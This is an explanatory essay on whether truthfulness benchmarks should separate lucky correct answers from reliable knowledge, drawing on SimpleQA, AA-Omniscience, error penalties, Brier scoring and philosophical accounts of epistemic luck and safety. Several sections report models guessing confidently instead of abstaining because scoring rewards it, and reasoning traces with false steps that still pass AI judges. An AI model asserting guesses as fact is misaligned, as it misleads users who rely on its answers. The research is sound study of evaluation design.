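# Should truthfulness evaluations distinguish lucky correct answers from reliable knowledge?

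## What factuality benchmarks score, and what makes a correct answer lucky

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to measure how often a language model gets facts right. Most such benchmarks score only the final answer, so a model that gives the right year for a treaty earns the same point whether it learned the date from a thousand documents or guessed a plausible year. The correct guess is lucky. A correct answer is lucky when the process that produced it could easily have given a wrong one, or when it was right for reasons unconnected with the fact. Philosophers have long argued over a similar difference in people, between knowing a thing and merely being right about it. Whether evaluations of models should also make this distinction depends first on what the benchmarks measure now and on what "luck" means.

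### How a short-answer benchmark works

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a convenient example because its design is simple. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, each with one reference answer. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote the questions, and each had to have a single answer that would not change over time and that a web page supported. They kept a question only if at least one reply from four OpenAI models was wrong, so the set is harder than a random selection of facts. A second annotator then answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues removed those on which the two annotators disagreed. After a third annotator tried a sample of 1,000 questions, they estimated that about 3% of the benchmark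 was still faulty.

A second language model receives the question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and returns one of three grades. "Correct" means the answer fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it. "Incorrect" means the answer contradicts the reference answer, even in a hedged way. "Not attempted" means the answer neither fully contains the reference answer nor contradicts it. This grade includes abstention, where a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

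The grader's instructions include the line "Hedging and guessing are permissible", provided that the response contains the reference answer and nothing in it contradicts that answer. A model that names Barack Obama's two daughters and adds that it is not sure gets full marks. This is a reasonable way to grade content, but it means that a guess that matches the reference answer counts as correct even when the model labels it a guess.

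The simplest summary of the grades is correct-only scoring, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero. Wei and colleagues also report the share correct among attempted questions, and mention rules that subtract points for errors. In their 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and declined 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35.0%. Among attempted questions, Claude scored higher, with 44.5% to GPT-4o's 38.0%. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) kept the format but removed erroneous and ambiguous questions. It found that models with access to tools score almost perfectly, so the test is informative only about what a model can recall unaided. *Cortex* (2026) still uses the three grades.

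A model's answers can also involve literal chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Sampling draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift weight towards the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

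Suppose a model gives 34% probability to the right birthplace and 33% to each of two wrong ones, all single tokens. Greedy decoding will return the right city on every run, while sampling at temperature 1 will return it about one time in three. One recorded answer per question is not enough to distinguish this model from one that puts 99% on the right city. Asking each question repeatedly helps. When Wei and colleagues did so 100 times at temperature 1, more frequent answers were more likely to be right.

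### Truthfulness, honesty and knowledge

The usual definition of truthfulness counts a lucky true statement as truthful, because it deliberately disregards why the system made the statement. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), which proposes standards for AI systems, calls a system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. Since hardly any system can say much without an occasional error, "truthful" in practice describes one that rarely states falsehoods. A guess can be both truthful and dishonest if the model flatly asserts something it does not believe.

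Evans and colleagues stopped there because an evaluator can check a statement against the world, but needs some way of finding out what a system believes to check the statement against its beliefs. Rewarding honesty alone could also push a system towards believing convenient falsehoods. They ultimately hope for what they call broad truthfulness, which includes being well calibrated, so that confidence matches accuracy, and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. But the standard they would enforce is avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A rash guess on an unsettled matter might breach that standard even if it later turned out true. A lucky guess on a benchmark passes because it is scored only against a reference answer that is already settled.

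Evans and colleagues take no strong position on how to ascribe beliefs to AI systems, but they expect a good method to identify beliefs that predict what the system does when it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. In this functional sense, a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it answers and draws inferences accordingly. "Knows" can also be used functionally. Using either word this way leaves open whether the model has a mind, or whether it can know anything in the sense that philosophers apply to people.

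Knowledge takes more than true belief. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is running, at the moment it shows the right time. They form a true belief about the time but don't know it. Requiring a good justification might exclude this case, since the clock was arguably a poor reason for the belief, but Edmund Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave two counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. He validly inferred his belief from good evidence, but it is true because of his own coins, which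 he knew nothing about. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces the search for a definition of knowledge to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s, including Russell's work.

### Which luck matters

Smith and the man who reads the stopped clock both have veritic luck, which means that, given how they formed their beliefs, they were lucky that the beliefs were true. Luck can also affect a belief without preventing knowledge. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, a bank teller looks up just as a robber's mask slips and clearly sees the face of the bank's president. The teller was lucky to get that evidence but, given the evidence, was not lucky to be right, and so knows who the robber is. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, attributes the difference to whether the basis of the belief, once the believer has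 it, could easily have led to a false belief, regardless of how the believer came by that basis.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists kinds of luck that do not prevent knowledge, which the philosopher Peter Unger identified in 1968. The fact itself may be an accident, as when a bystander sees two cars collide. The knower may be lucky to exist, like the only survivor of a plane crash, or lucky to still be able to think after a bullet narrowly missed the vital parts of the brain.

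Language models often benefit from harmless luck. An obscure fact may be in the training data only because one enthusiast wrote a web page about it, or a search tool may happen to find the one good source. If the model then reliably gives the right answer because of that source, it is in the same position as the teller, and an evaluation has no reason to mark it down. Everything a model learns is partly an accident of what people wrote, but that is no objection to distinguishing lucky answers from reliable knowledge. An answer is lucky in the sense that matters when, given the information the model has to go on, it is true only by chance.

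### A guess, a shortcut or a false step

The clearest way to be right by luck is to guess blindly. Ordinary benchmarks don't show which answers are guesses, but Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, built an artificial task that does. The model Qwen3-32B received a table of five candidates with one entry missing. The instructions forbade assumptions, and the model could have obtained the entry with a single tool call. Bronder paired each prompt with two hidden values for the entry, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong, so a firm answer without the call had to be a guess. In 64 such cases, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by accident. Scoring only correctness would have given it 54 out of 64, although the information it had seen supported only 43 of its answers.

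The near-even split between hits and misses is what the pairing should produce. Another model, Gemma 4, made the tool call in all 512 responses of a separate run and never guessed, so the experiment doesn't measure how common blind guessing is in ordinary use.

A model can also answer correctly by using a shortcut, a cue that often accompanies the right answer but does not guarantee it. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored a fact about the author, or it may have relied on her Swedish-sounding name. The name would also give the right answer for most Swedes, but the wrong one for a Swedish emigrant's daughter born in Chicago. The researchers examined 1,209 test items that GPT-2 XL, an early and small language model, answers correctly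 and that earlier work had treated as recalled facts. They judged that 510 probably rest on heuristics, and that in 365 the subject is so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact.

These are inferences from the wording of the items and from how often people look the subjects up on Wikipedia. A Swedish name in the prompt does not prove that the model used the name to answer. To get cleaner examples, Saynova and colleagues generated names of people who do not exist. The model cannot have memorised anything about these people, so if it confidently gives a birthplace, a cue must have produced that answer.

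The kind of luck closest to Gettier's is reaching a correct answer through reasoning that looks sound but contains a false step. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 such traces in which the final answer was correct but the reasoning contained an error. Most of the errors were harmless. Eight were in exploratory passages or were corrected by the model, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. In the remaining two, the argument for the answer failed. One of these questions asked in part whether a certain parameter rises or falls when a mute is placed on a violin's bridge. The model's argument did not establish the direction, but its answer was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the parameter.

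*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, reports a much larger figure. Of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still end in the right answer. Not all of these answers are lucky, because in some traces the model corrects itself. Separating the lucky answers automatically is also difficult. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three AI judges on mathematical solutions that had a wrong number planted in the middle but kept the correct final answer. The judges accepted these solutions at their usual rates of 93%, 98% and 92%. When only the final answer was wrong, acceptance fell to between 18% and 71%.

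A false step in a model's explanation is a sign that its correct answer was lucky only to the extent that the answer depended on that step. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea of epistemic luck to systems that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly, and classes their success as lucky. This seems too hasty, because people recognise faces very reliably but explain poorly how they do it. If a model's explanation has little connection with the process that produced the answer, an error in the explanation is little evidence about whether that process was reliable.

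### "Unknown but answered correctly"

Some researchers already give lucky answers their own category. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training models to answer in line with what they know. It sorts responses by whether the model knew the answer and what it then did, a scheme taken from earlier work by Xue and colleagues. Two of the six resulting categories earn credit in the score the paper calls truthfulness.

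| | Answered correctly | Answered incorrectly | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known** | credit | no credit | no credit |
| **Unknown** | no credit | no credit | credit |

Correct-only scoring would give a point for every answer in the first column. This scheme gives none for an answer that is "unknown but answered correctly", and the model would have scored higher by refusing. The meaning of "truthfulness" has changed since Evans and colleagues, under whose definition that answer is as truthful as any other correct one.

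To test whether a model knows the answer to a question, Dong and colleagues sample six answers at temperature 0.2, with a different worked example in the prompt each time, and treat the question as known if at least one answer is right. They reason that a model with the relevant knowledge has an even chance of answering correctly on each try. Such a model would miss all six with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, so six misses are good evidence that it does not know the answer.

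However, one correct answer in six tries is poor evidence that the model has the fact. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing right on each try and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one correct answer in six is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Nearly half of such questions would go into the "known" row, and a correct guess on any of them would then earn full credit. Requiring four or five correct answers out of six would keep most of these guesses out, but it would also classify some questions as unknown even though the model has the fact and often fails to produce it.

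## What correct-only scoring does with guesses

Correct-only scoring never gives a model a reason to decline a question. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p, which is higher than the score for abstaining whenever p is above zero, even if the model would be wrong 99 times in 100.

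Suppose a model knows the answers to 400 of the 1,000 short-answer questions in a benchmark. If it declines the other 600, it scores 40%. If it guesses at all of them and is right 10% of the time, it gets another 60 correct and scores 46%. Its knowledge is the same in both cases. Of its 460 correct answers, 60 (13%) are lucky, and guessing also produced 540 false statements.

The share of correct answers that are lucky depends on how much the model knows and how easy the questions are to guess. With four answer options and blind guessing, the same model would get 150 lucky answers, 27% of its correct total. A model that knows 900 of the 1,000 short answers and guesses the rest at 10% gets ten lucky answers, about 1% of its correct total. Luck therefore distorts scores most on hard benchmarks, which also best separate the leading models.

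A success rate of 10% is realistic for short answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to guess. Without it, the model answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. When told to make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, and gave no answer to 1.5%. So about 9% of the additional attempts succeeded. Blind guesses at names and dates would almost never succeed, so these were educated guesses, and some may have been facts the model had partly learned.

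The instruction also changed the ranking. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, hardly ever abstained in either run. It led GPT-5-mini 20.6% to 16.0% when the prompt did not mention guessing, but trailed 20.2% to 21.8% when both models had the instruction. Much of its original lead came from guessing more often.

### Putting a price on errors

The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). A penalty of L = t/(1 − t) therefore makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t.

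At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points on average. The table shows results at several thresholds for the model that knows 400 answers and guesses at the other 600.

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Expected value of a 10% guess | Total if the model guesses | Total if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
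| 0 | 0 | +0.1 | 460 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | −80 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −1,160 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −4,400 | 400 |

Giving partial credit for abstention creates the same incentives. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, answering again has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 75%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a proposal for scoring abstention, credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

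### The case for changing the main benchmarks

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known recent argument for such penalties. Kalai and colleagues first prove that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, leads to some errors even if every training document is true. A model that closely matched the statistics of its training text would still produce some falsehoods, because generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

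Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this because developers choose between models and training methods largely by benchmark scores. They examined ten influential benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate replies on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

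The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of models' guessing it causes. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of questions unanswered even though its developer was competing on the same leaderboards, so the incentive can be resisted. But it will persist as models improve. OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer. A model would still gain by guessing at those under correct-only scoring.

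Kalai and colleagues doubt that another specialised hallucination test would help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose adding a confidence target to the existing benchmarks. Each prompt would include an instruction to answer only if confidence exceeds t, and would state the penalty for an error. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2; the 2026 version corrects it to 3.) Stating the target matters because a model with 60% confidence should answer if an error loses one point but abstain if it loses three. If the prompt doesn't specify the penalty, the model has to guess it, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

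The 2026 version calls this an "open rubric" and tests it on four models with a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. Under ordinary correct-only scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score. Grok 4 fell from 49% to 36% and GPT-5 from 49% to 42%, although both made fewer errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised all four scores. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

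The penalty rewarded the safeguard even when the prompt didn't mention it. Under an unstated one-point penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.05 without the safeguard and 0.28 with it. Stating the penalty mainly helped GPT-5 without the safeguard, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.18 because it abstained more. But stating it did not make the models good at judging their own chances of being right. At stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

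Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could therefore do well on open rubrics and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. Testing the model with and without a stated penalty would show whether it does.

Other researchers have adopted parts of the proposal. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of models that process images and video, states the scoring rule in two versions of its prompt. One gives 3 points for a correct answer and deducts 1 for an error, which makes answering worthwhile above 25% confidence. The other gives 1 and deducts 4, which raises the threshold to 80%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends reporting scores across a range of penalties. A model scores better than it would by always abstaining exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the threshold, so these scores show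 how large the penalty must be before the model stops being worth consulting.

Some developers also train models directly to abstain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using about 3% of the reinforcement-learning mixture to train the model Beam to answer factual questions when it knows the answer and abstain when it does not. The report treats how often the model abstains as a trade-off, since too little abstention leaves confident errors and too much makes the model unhelpful.

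### AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark around a penalty for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, which models answer without tools. The models are instructed to be clear if they do not know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instruction does not include the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

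A grading model sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

The score runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and abstentions add nothing, and an error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be correct.

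The grading rules also treat hedged guesses more strictly than SimpleQA does. In one example for the grader, the question is who first proposed a certain thought experiment, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. A response that claims not to know but suggests it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet counts as not attempted. If an equally uncertain model answered only "Carl Ginet", it would get the full point, because the rule denies credit to a guess only when the response admits to guessing.

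At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but they made many more errors. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right, rather than abstaining or answering partially. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that, under their formula, a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model that answered everything with 50% accuracy would score 25 and beat one that always refused.

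Current models do much better, although Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2025. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini's hallucination rate was 11%, measured as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. Together with its net score, this implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

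Correct-only scoring would put Fable about nine points ahead, while the index puts Gemini eight points ahead. The order changes when the penalty for each error is roughly half a point. Which model is better for a given user depends on whether an error harms that user more or less than this penalty implies.

The benchmark has also attracted some attention outside the company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience in its section on factuality. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues quoted that year's edition of the report on how hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction".

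### Correcting for guesses in human exams

Examiners had to deal with guessing long before language models existed. The traditional correction for a multiple-choice test with k options per question is

score = R − W/(k − 1),

where R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong ones and omitted questions count for nothing. Someone who guesses blindly at G questions can expect G/k right answers and G(k − 1)/k wrong ones. Dividing the wrong answers by k − 1 gives G/k, the expected number of lucky ones, so subtracting it leaves the number of questions the person knew. With five options, each error costs a quarter of a point.

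In the earlier formula, a threshold of 1/k gives a penalty of 1/(k − 1). With this penalty, a blind guess scores zero on average, and any better guess has a positive expected score. The model with 460 right answers and 540 wrong ones got 10% of its guesses right, as if it were choosing blindly among ten options, so the correction gives 460 − 540/9 = 400, which is the number of answers it knew. But the correction recovers only this total and doesn't identify which 60 answers were lucky.

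The correction for guessing also assumes that every wrong answer is a failed blind guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a wrong answer may not come from random guessing, since models also reproduce human misconceptions. The correction subtracts too much when an error comes from a misconception, because that error can't be used to estimate how many other questions the model guessed correctly. It subtracts too little if the model can rule out some options before guessing.

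Some large exams still penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, and note that the American SAT, AP and GRE tests once did too. The College Board dropped the penalty from its AP exams in 2011 and from the SAT in 2016.

The main argument against a penalty is that students with the same partial knowledge can score differently because some are more willing to guess. Suppose two students can each rule out two of the five options on 12 questions. A guess among the remaining three is worth 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/4, or one sixth of a point, so a bold student who answers all 12 gains two points on average. A cautious student who leaves them blank gains nothing. When wrong answers carry no penalty and the instructions tell everyone to answer every question, this difference largely disappears and the rules become simpler. Chance then affects everyone's score without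 favouring any particular student.

This argument is weaker for language models. An exam is meant to measure what students know, so their willingness to guess is a nuisance. A truthfulness evaluation should measure a model's willingness to guess, because people who rely on the model will receive its wrong guesses along with its right ones.

### Asking again with the options rotated

With multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can check for guessing more directly by asking each question several times with the options in a different order. If there are four options, the evaluator can move each one along one place each time, so that the correct option appears once in each position. The model gets the point only if it picks the correct option in all four versions.

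A blind guesser passes a single version with probability 1/4. If its guesses are independent, it passes all four with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. On the 600 questions it did not know, the model in the example would get about 150 right in a single pass and about two under rotation. A model that always picks A would score 25% in a single pass if the correct answers are evenly spread, and 0% under rotation. For k options, the chance of passing by luck falls from 1/k to (1/k)ᵏ, and the evaluator has to run the test k times.

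Unlike a penalty, rotation withholds credit from most individual guesses that happen to be right. It works well against random guessing and preferences for a letter or position, but it does nothing about guesses based on the content of the options. If a model knows nothing about a treaty but always chooses the most familiar-looking date, it will choose the same date in every order. When that date is correct, the model passes all four versions. Requiring four correct answers also denies a model some points it deserves, because a single slip loses the question. Strict accuracy applies the same all-or-nothing rule to different wordings of a question.

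### What grading confidence adds

Penalties for wrong answers affect whether a model chooses to answer, but a lucky correct answer still earns the same full point as one the model knew. With a penalty of three points, the guessing model in the example still earns 60 points for its 60 lucky answers and does badly only because its other 540 guesses were wrong. A model that made one lucky guess and no wrong ones would get the same score as if it had known the answer.

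A penalty also fails to deter a model that overestimates its chances. If the model thinks an answer has a 90% chance of being right when the chance is 10%, it will answer at every threshold in the table except 0.9, where it would be indifferent between answering and abstaining. The rule also encourages uncertain answers when the model's confidence is above the threshold. At t = 0.75, a model that is 80% sure should answer, and it will get full credit four times out of five.

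Grading confidence as well as answers seems to address this. The evaluator asks the model for a probability q that its answer is correct and computes the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is lowest when q = p, so a model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right.

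The Brier score, where lower is better, separates an admitted lucky guess from a confident answer. A known answer given with 100% confidence scores 0, while a correct guess given with 10% confidence scores 0.81. The same guess would have scored 0.01 if it had been wrong, so on a single question an honest guesser gets a better score for being wrong than for being right, though this evens out over many questions.

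The method depends on how well a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the two on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems. The models trained for the paper were more accurate when they were more confident. Among the other frontier models tested, this was true only of OpenAI's, and for the rest accuracy hardly varied with confidence. Those models date from late 2025, but the result shows that high stated confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy unless training has made it informative.

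Even perfect confidence reports would not turn guesses into knowledge. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence q, a share q is correct. The model in the example would be perfectly calibrated if it gave its 400 known answers with 100% confidence and its 600 guesses with 10%, since 60 of the guesses are right. It still would not know those 60 answers, because each came from a process that is wrong nine times out of ten. Similarly, someone who gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on four is perfectly calibrated but does not know how it will land.

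Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases in their 2026 paper to show that calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, does not measure hallucination. A model that always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error if its answers are all wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if they are all right.

Shortcuts are a harder problem, because a calibrated model can use one with high confidence. Suppose a model infers birthplaces from surnames, is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence. It would answer even under a nine-point penalty for wrong answers, and each correct answer would get a Brier score of 0.0025, close to the perfect score of 0. But it would also give a Swedish birthplace, with the same confidence, for a Swedish emigrant's daughter who was born in Chicago.

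## Safety: could the model easily have been wrong?

To catch correct answers that rest on a shortcut, such as a surname, an evaluator has to consider what other answers the same process could easily have given. Philosophers call this condition on knowledge safety. A belief is safe if, formed the same way, it could not easily have been false. Safety in this sense is unrelated to whether an AI system is dangerous.

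### What safety requires

Three philosophers gave the safety condition its standard forms. *Safety*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, gives Ernest Sosa's 1999 definition, on which a belief that p is safe if the person "would not believe that p without it being so that p". Timothy Williamson wrote in 2000 that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". *Knowledge Under Threat* (Bogardus 2012) gives Duncan Pritchard's 2005 version, on which if someone knows that p, their belief that p is true in nearly all, if not all, nearby possible worlds where they form it in the same way. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and it is nearby, or close, if it differs little from the actual world.

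A simple version, which later writers often start from, is:

A person's belief that p, formed on basis B, is safe if and only if p is true in every close possible world where the person believes p on basis B.

The basis is whatever the belief rests on, such as a look at a clock or a friend's word. Suppose someone reads a departure time from a printed timetable but could easily have guessed instead. A wrong guess in a close world doesn't make the actual belief unsafe, because the guess would have had a different basis. Similarly, if a model looks up a date in a good database, its poor memory for dates doesn't make that answer unsafe.

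Worlds in which the person forms no belief don't matter either. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, someone sees a car coming but could easily have been looking at a squirrel instead, and their belief about the car is still safe. So if a model answers a question correctly on some runs and abstains on the rest, its correct answers can still be safe, because only wrong answers count against safety.

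Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any close world. Pritchard allows none in the closest worlds but tolerates more error as worlds become less similar to ours. His weaker version is easier to use in testing, since almost any model will fail the stricter one if an evaluator tries enough variations. Williamson's version can't serve as a test because he holds that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we would attribute knowledge in them. An evaluator would have to decide whether the model knows the answer before applying the test.

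### Why long odds are not enough

Safety differs from high probability. In *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, Pritchard (2013) imagines two people with losing tickets in a lottery with odds of a billion to one. After the draw, one concludes from the long odds that they have lost, while the other reads the result in a reliable newspaper. Both are right, but intuitively only the newspaper reader knows, even though the reader is more likely to be mistaken. If newspapers misprint one lottery result in a million, the reader's risk of error is a thousand times higher than the other ticket-holder's.

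Safety explains the intuition in terms of how much would have to be different for each belief to be false. The first ticket-holder would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. The newspaper would have been wrong only if someone had mistyped the result and several copyeditors had missed the error.

Williamson also argues that "safe" doesn't ordinarily mean "at small risk". If someone is safe from being shot by each person who might shoot them, they are safe from being shot. This wouldn't follow if "safe" meant "at small risk", because small risks add up. For example, a model that gives 1,000 answers, each with a 1% chance of error, will make ten mistakes on average.

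There is no agreed measure of closeness, and everyday judgements don't supply one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people readily say a veteran police officer knows a rookie will not disarm a mugger by shooting a bullet down the barrel of the mugger's gun. Yet such a shot is more likely than winning a large lottery and, like a lottery win, would take only a small change in events, in this case the bullet's path.

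### Truths that could not have been false

The simple definition fails for mathematics. *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* (Zhao, 2021) discusses Pritchard's example of a person who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator without realising that it is broken and displays random numbers. The calculator happens to display 156, so the person's belief is true by luck. But 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, so the belief counts as safe under the definition.

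The same problem arises for facts that could have been different, but not easily. Benchmarks contain many such facts because benchmark writers look for answers that will not change. By the time a model sees the SimpleQA question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, there is no close world in which anyone but Michio Sugeno received the award. Under the simple definition, even a blind guess of "Sugeno" would be safe, as would every other correct answer to a question about settled facts.

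The usual fix is to consider every belief that the same basis could have produced, including beliefs in other propositions. The broken calculator could easily have displayed 157, so the belief that the answer is 156 is unsafe. Likewise, "Sugeno" is a safe answer only if the model could not easily have named someone else.

This repair also partly answers Piller's complaint in *Beware of Safety* (2019) that we have no real interest in whether a particular belief is safely true. Piller says we want to be safe from error ourselves, which means being able to get the right answer, whatever it is. An evaluator wants a model to have the same ability.

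However, the repair doesn't specify how many other beliefs to include. In a case Zhao takes from Sven Bernecker, Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a match ended, and the customer correctly tells her it was a tie. The fans there are reliable about who won but often wrong about scores, and this one could easily have given her a score instead. Mia seems to know that the match was a tie. Her belief is unsafe if its basis is "what a fan in this bar says", because that includes the wrong scores, but the scores are irrelevant if its basis is "a fan's statement that the match was a tie". Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any process belongs to broader and narrower types, which can have different error rates.

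Zhao argues that no way of drawing the line gives the right result in both of two similar cases:

- Roger asks his friend Novak whether the British intelligence service MI6 secretly keeps human brains alive in vats and feeds them artificial experiences. Novak wrongly believes that it does and lies to hide this, so he accidentally tells Roger the truth. Novak is reliable on every other topic, and the technology does not exist, so Roger could not easily have got a false answer. His belief looks safe, although it is true by luck.
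- Stella, a creationist, teaches evolution from reliable notes. Her school requires her to pretend that she believes what she teaches. Her pupils learn from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and most philosophers would say that they know it.

A defender of safety could argue that Roger's belief is unsafe because he might easily have formed another, false belief on Novak's word: that Novak believes what he told him. But Stella's pupils could just as easily have formed the same false belief about her, so they would lose their knowledge too. If beliefs about what the speaker believes don't count, the pupils keep their knowledge, but Roger's lucky belief is safe. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's version of the repair fails even for necessary truths.

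An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by counting only answers to the question asked, which Zhao considers as a possible defence. The broken calculator then fails, while Mia and Stella's pupils pass. Roger also passes, so the rule misses errors that consistently cancel out. For example, a model that has stored both the start and end of a king's reign as ten years later than they were will give the right length for the reign however the user words the question.

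The restriction also lets a model pass by using a shortcut. A model that relies on Lindgren's surname will probably answer "Sweden" in every wording. To find the weakness, an evaluator has to suspect that the model is relying on the name and ask about other people with Swedish surnames. A test that stays with one question can show that the model wouldn't easily have answered it wrongly without showing that its method is good.

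### The water that was nearly poisoned

Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. In a case by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, someone pours a glass of water and drinks it, correctly believing that it is pure. A person nearby has just won a lottery. If that person had lost, they would have spitefully added a tasteless, odourless, colourless toxin to the water, and the drinker would still have believed it was pure. Neta and Rohrbaugh think the drinker knows the water is pure, even though this belief could easily have been false.

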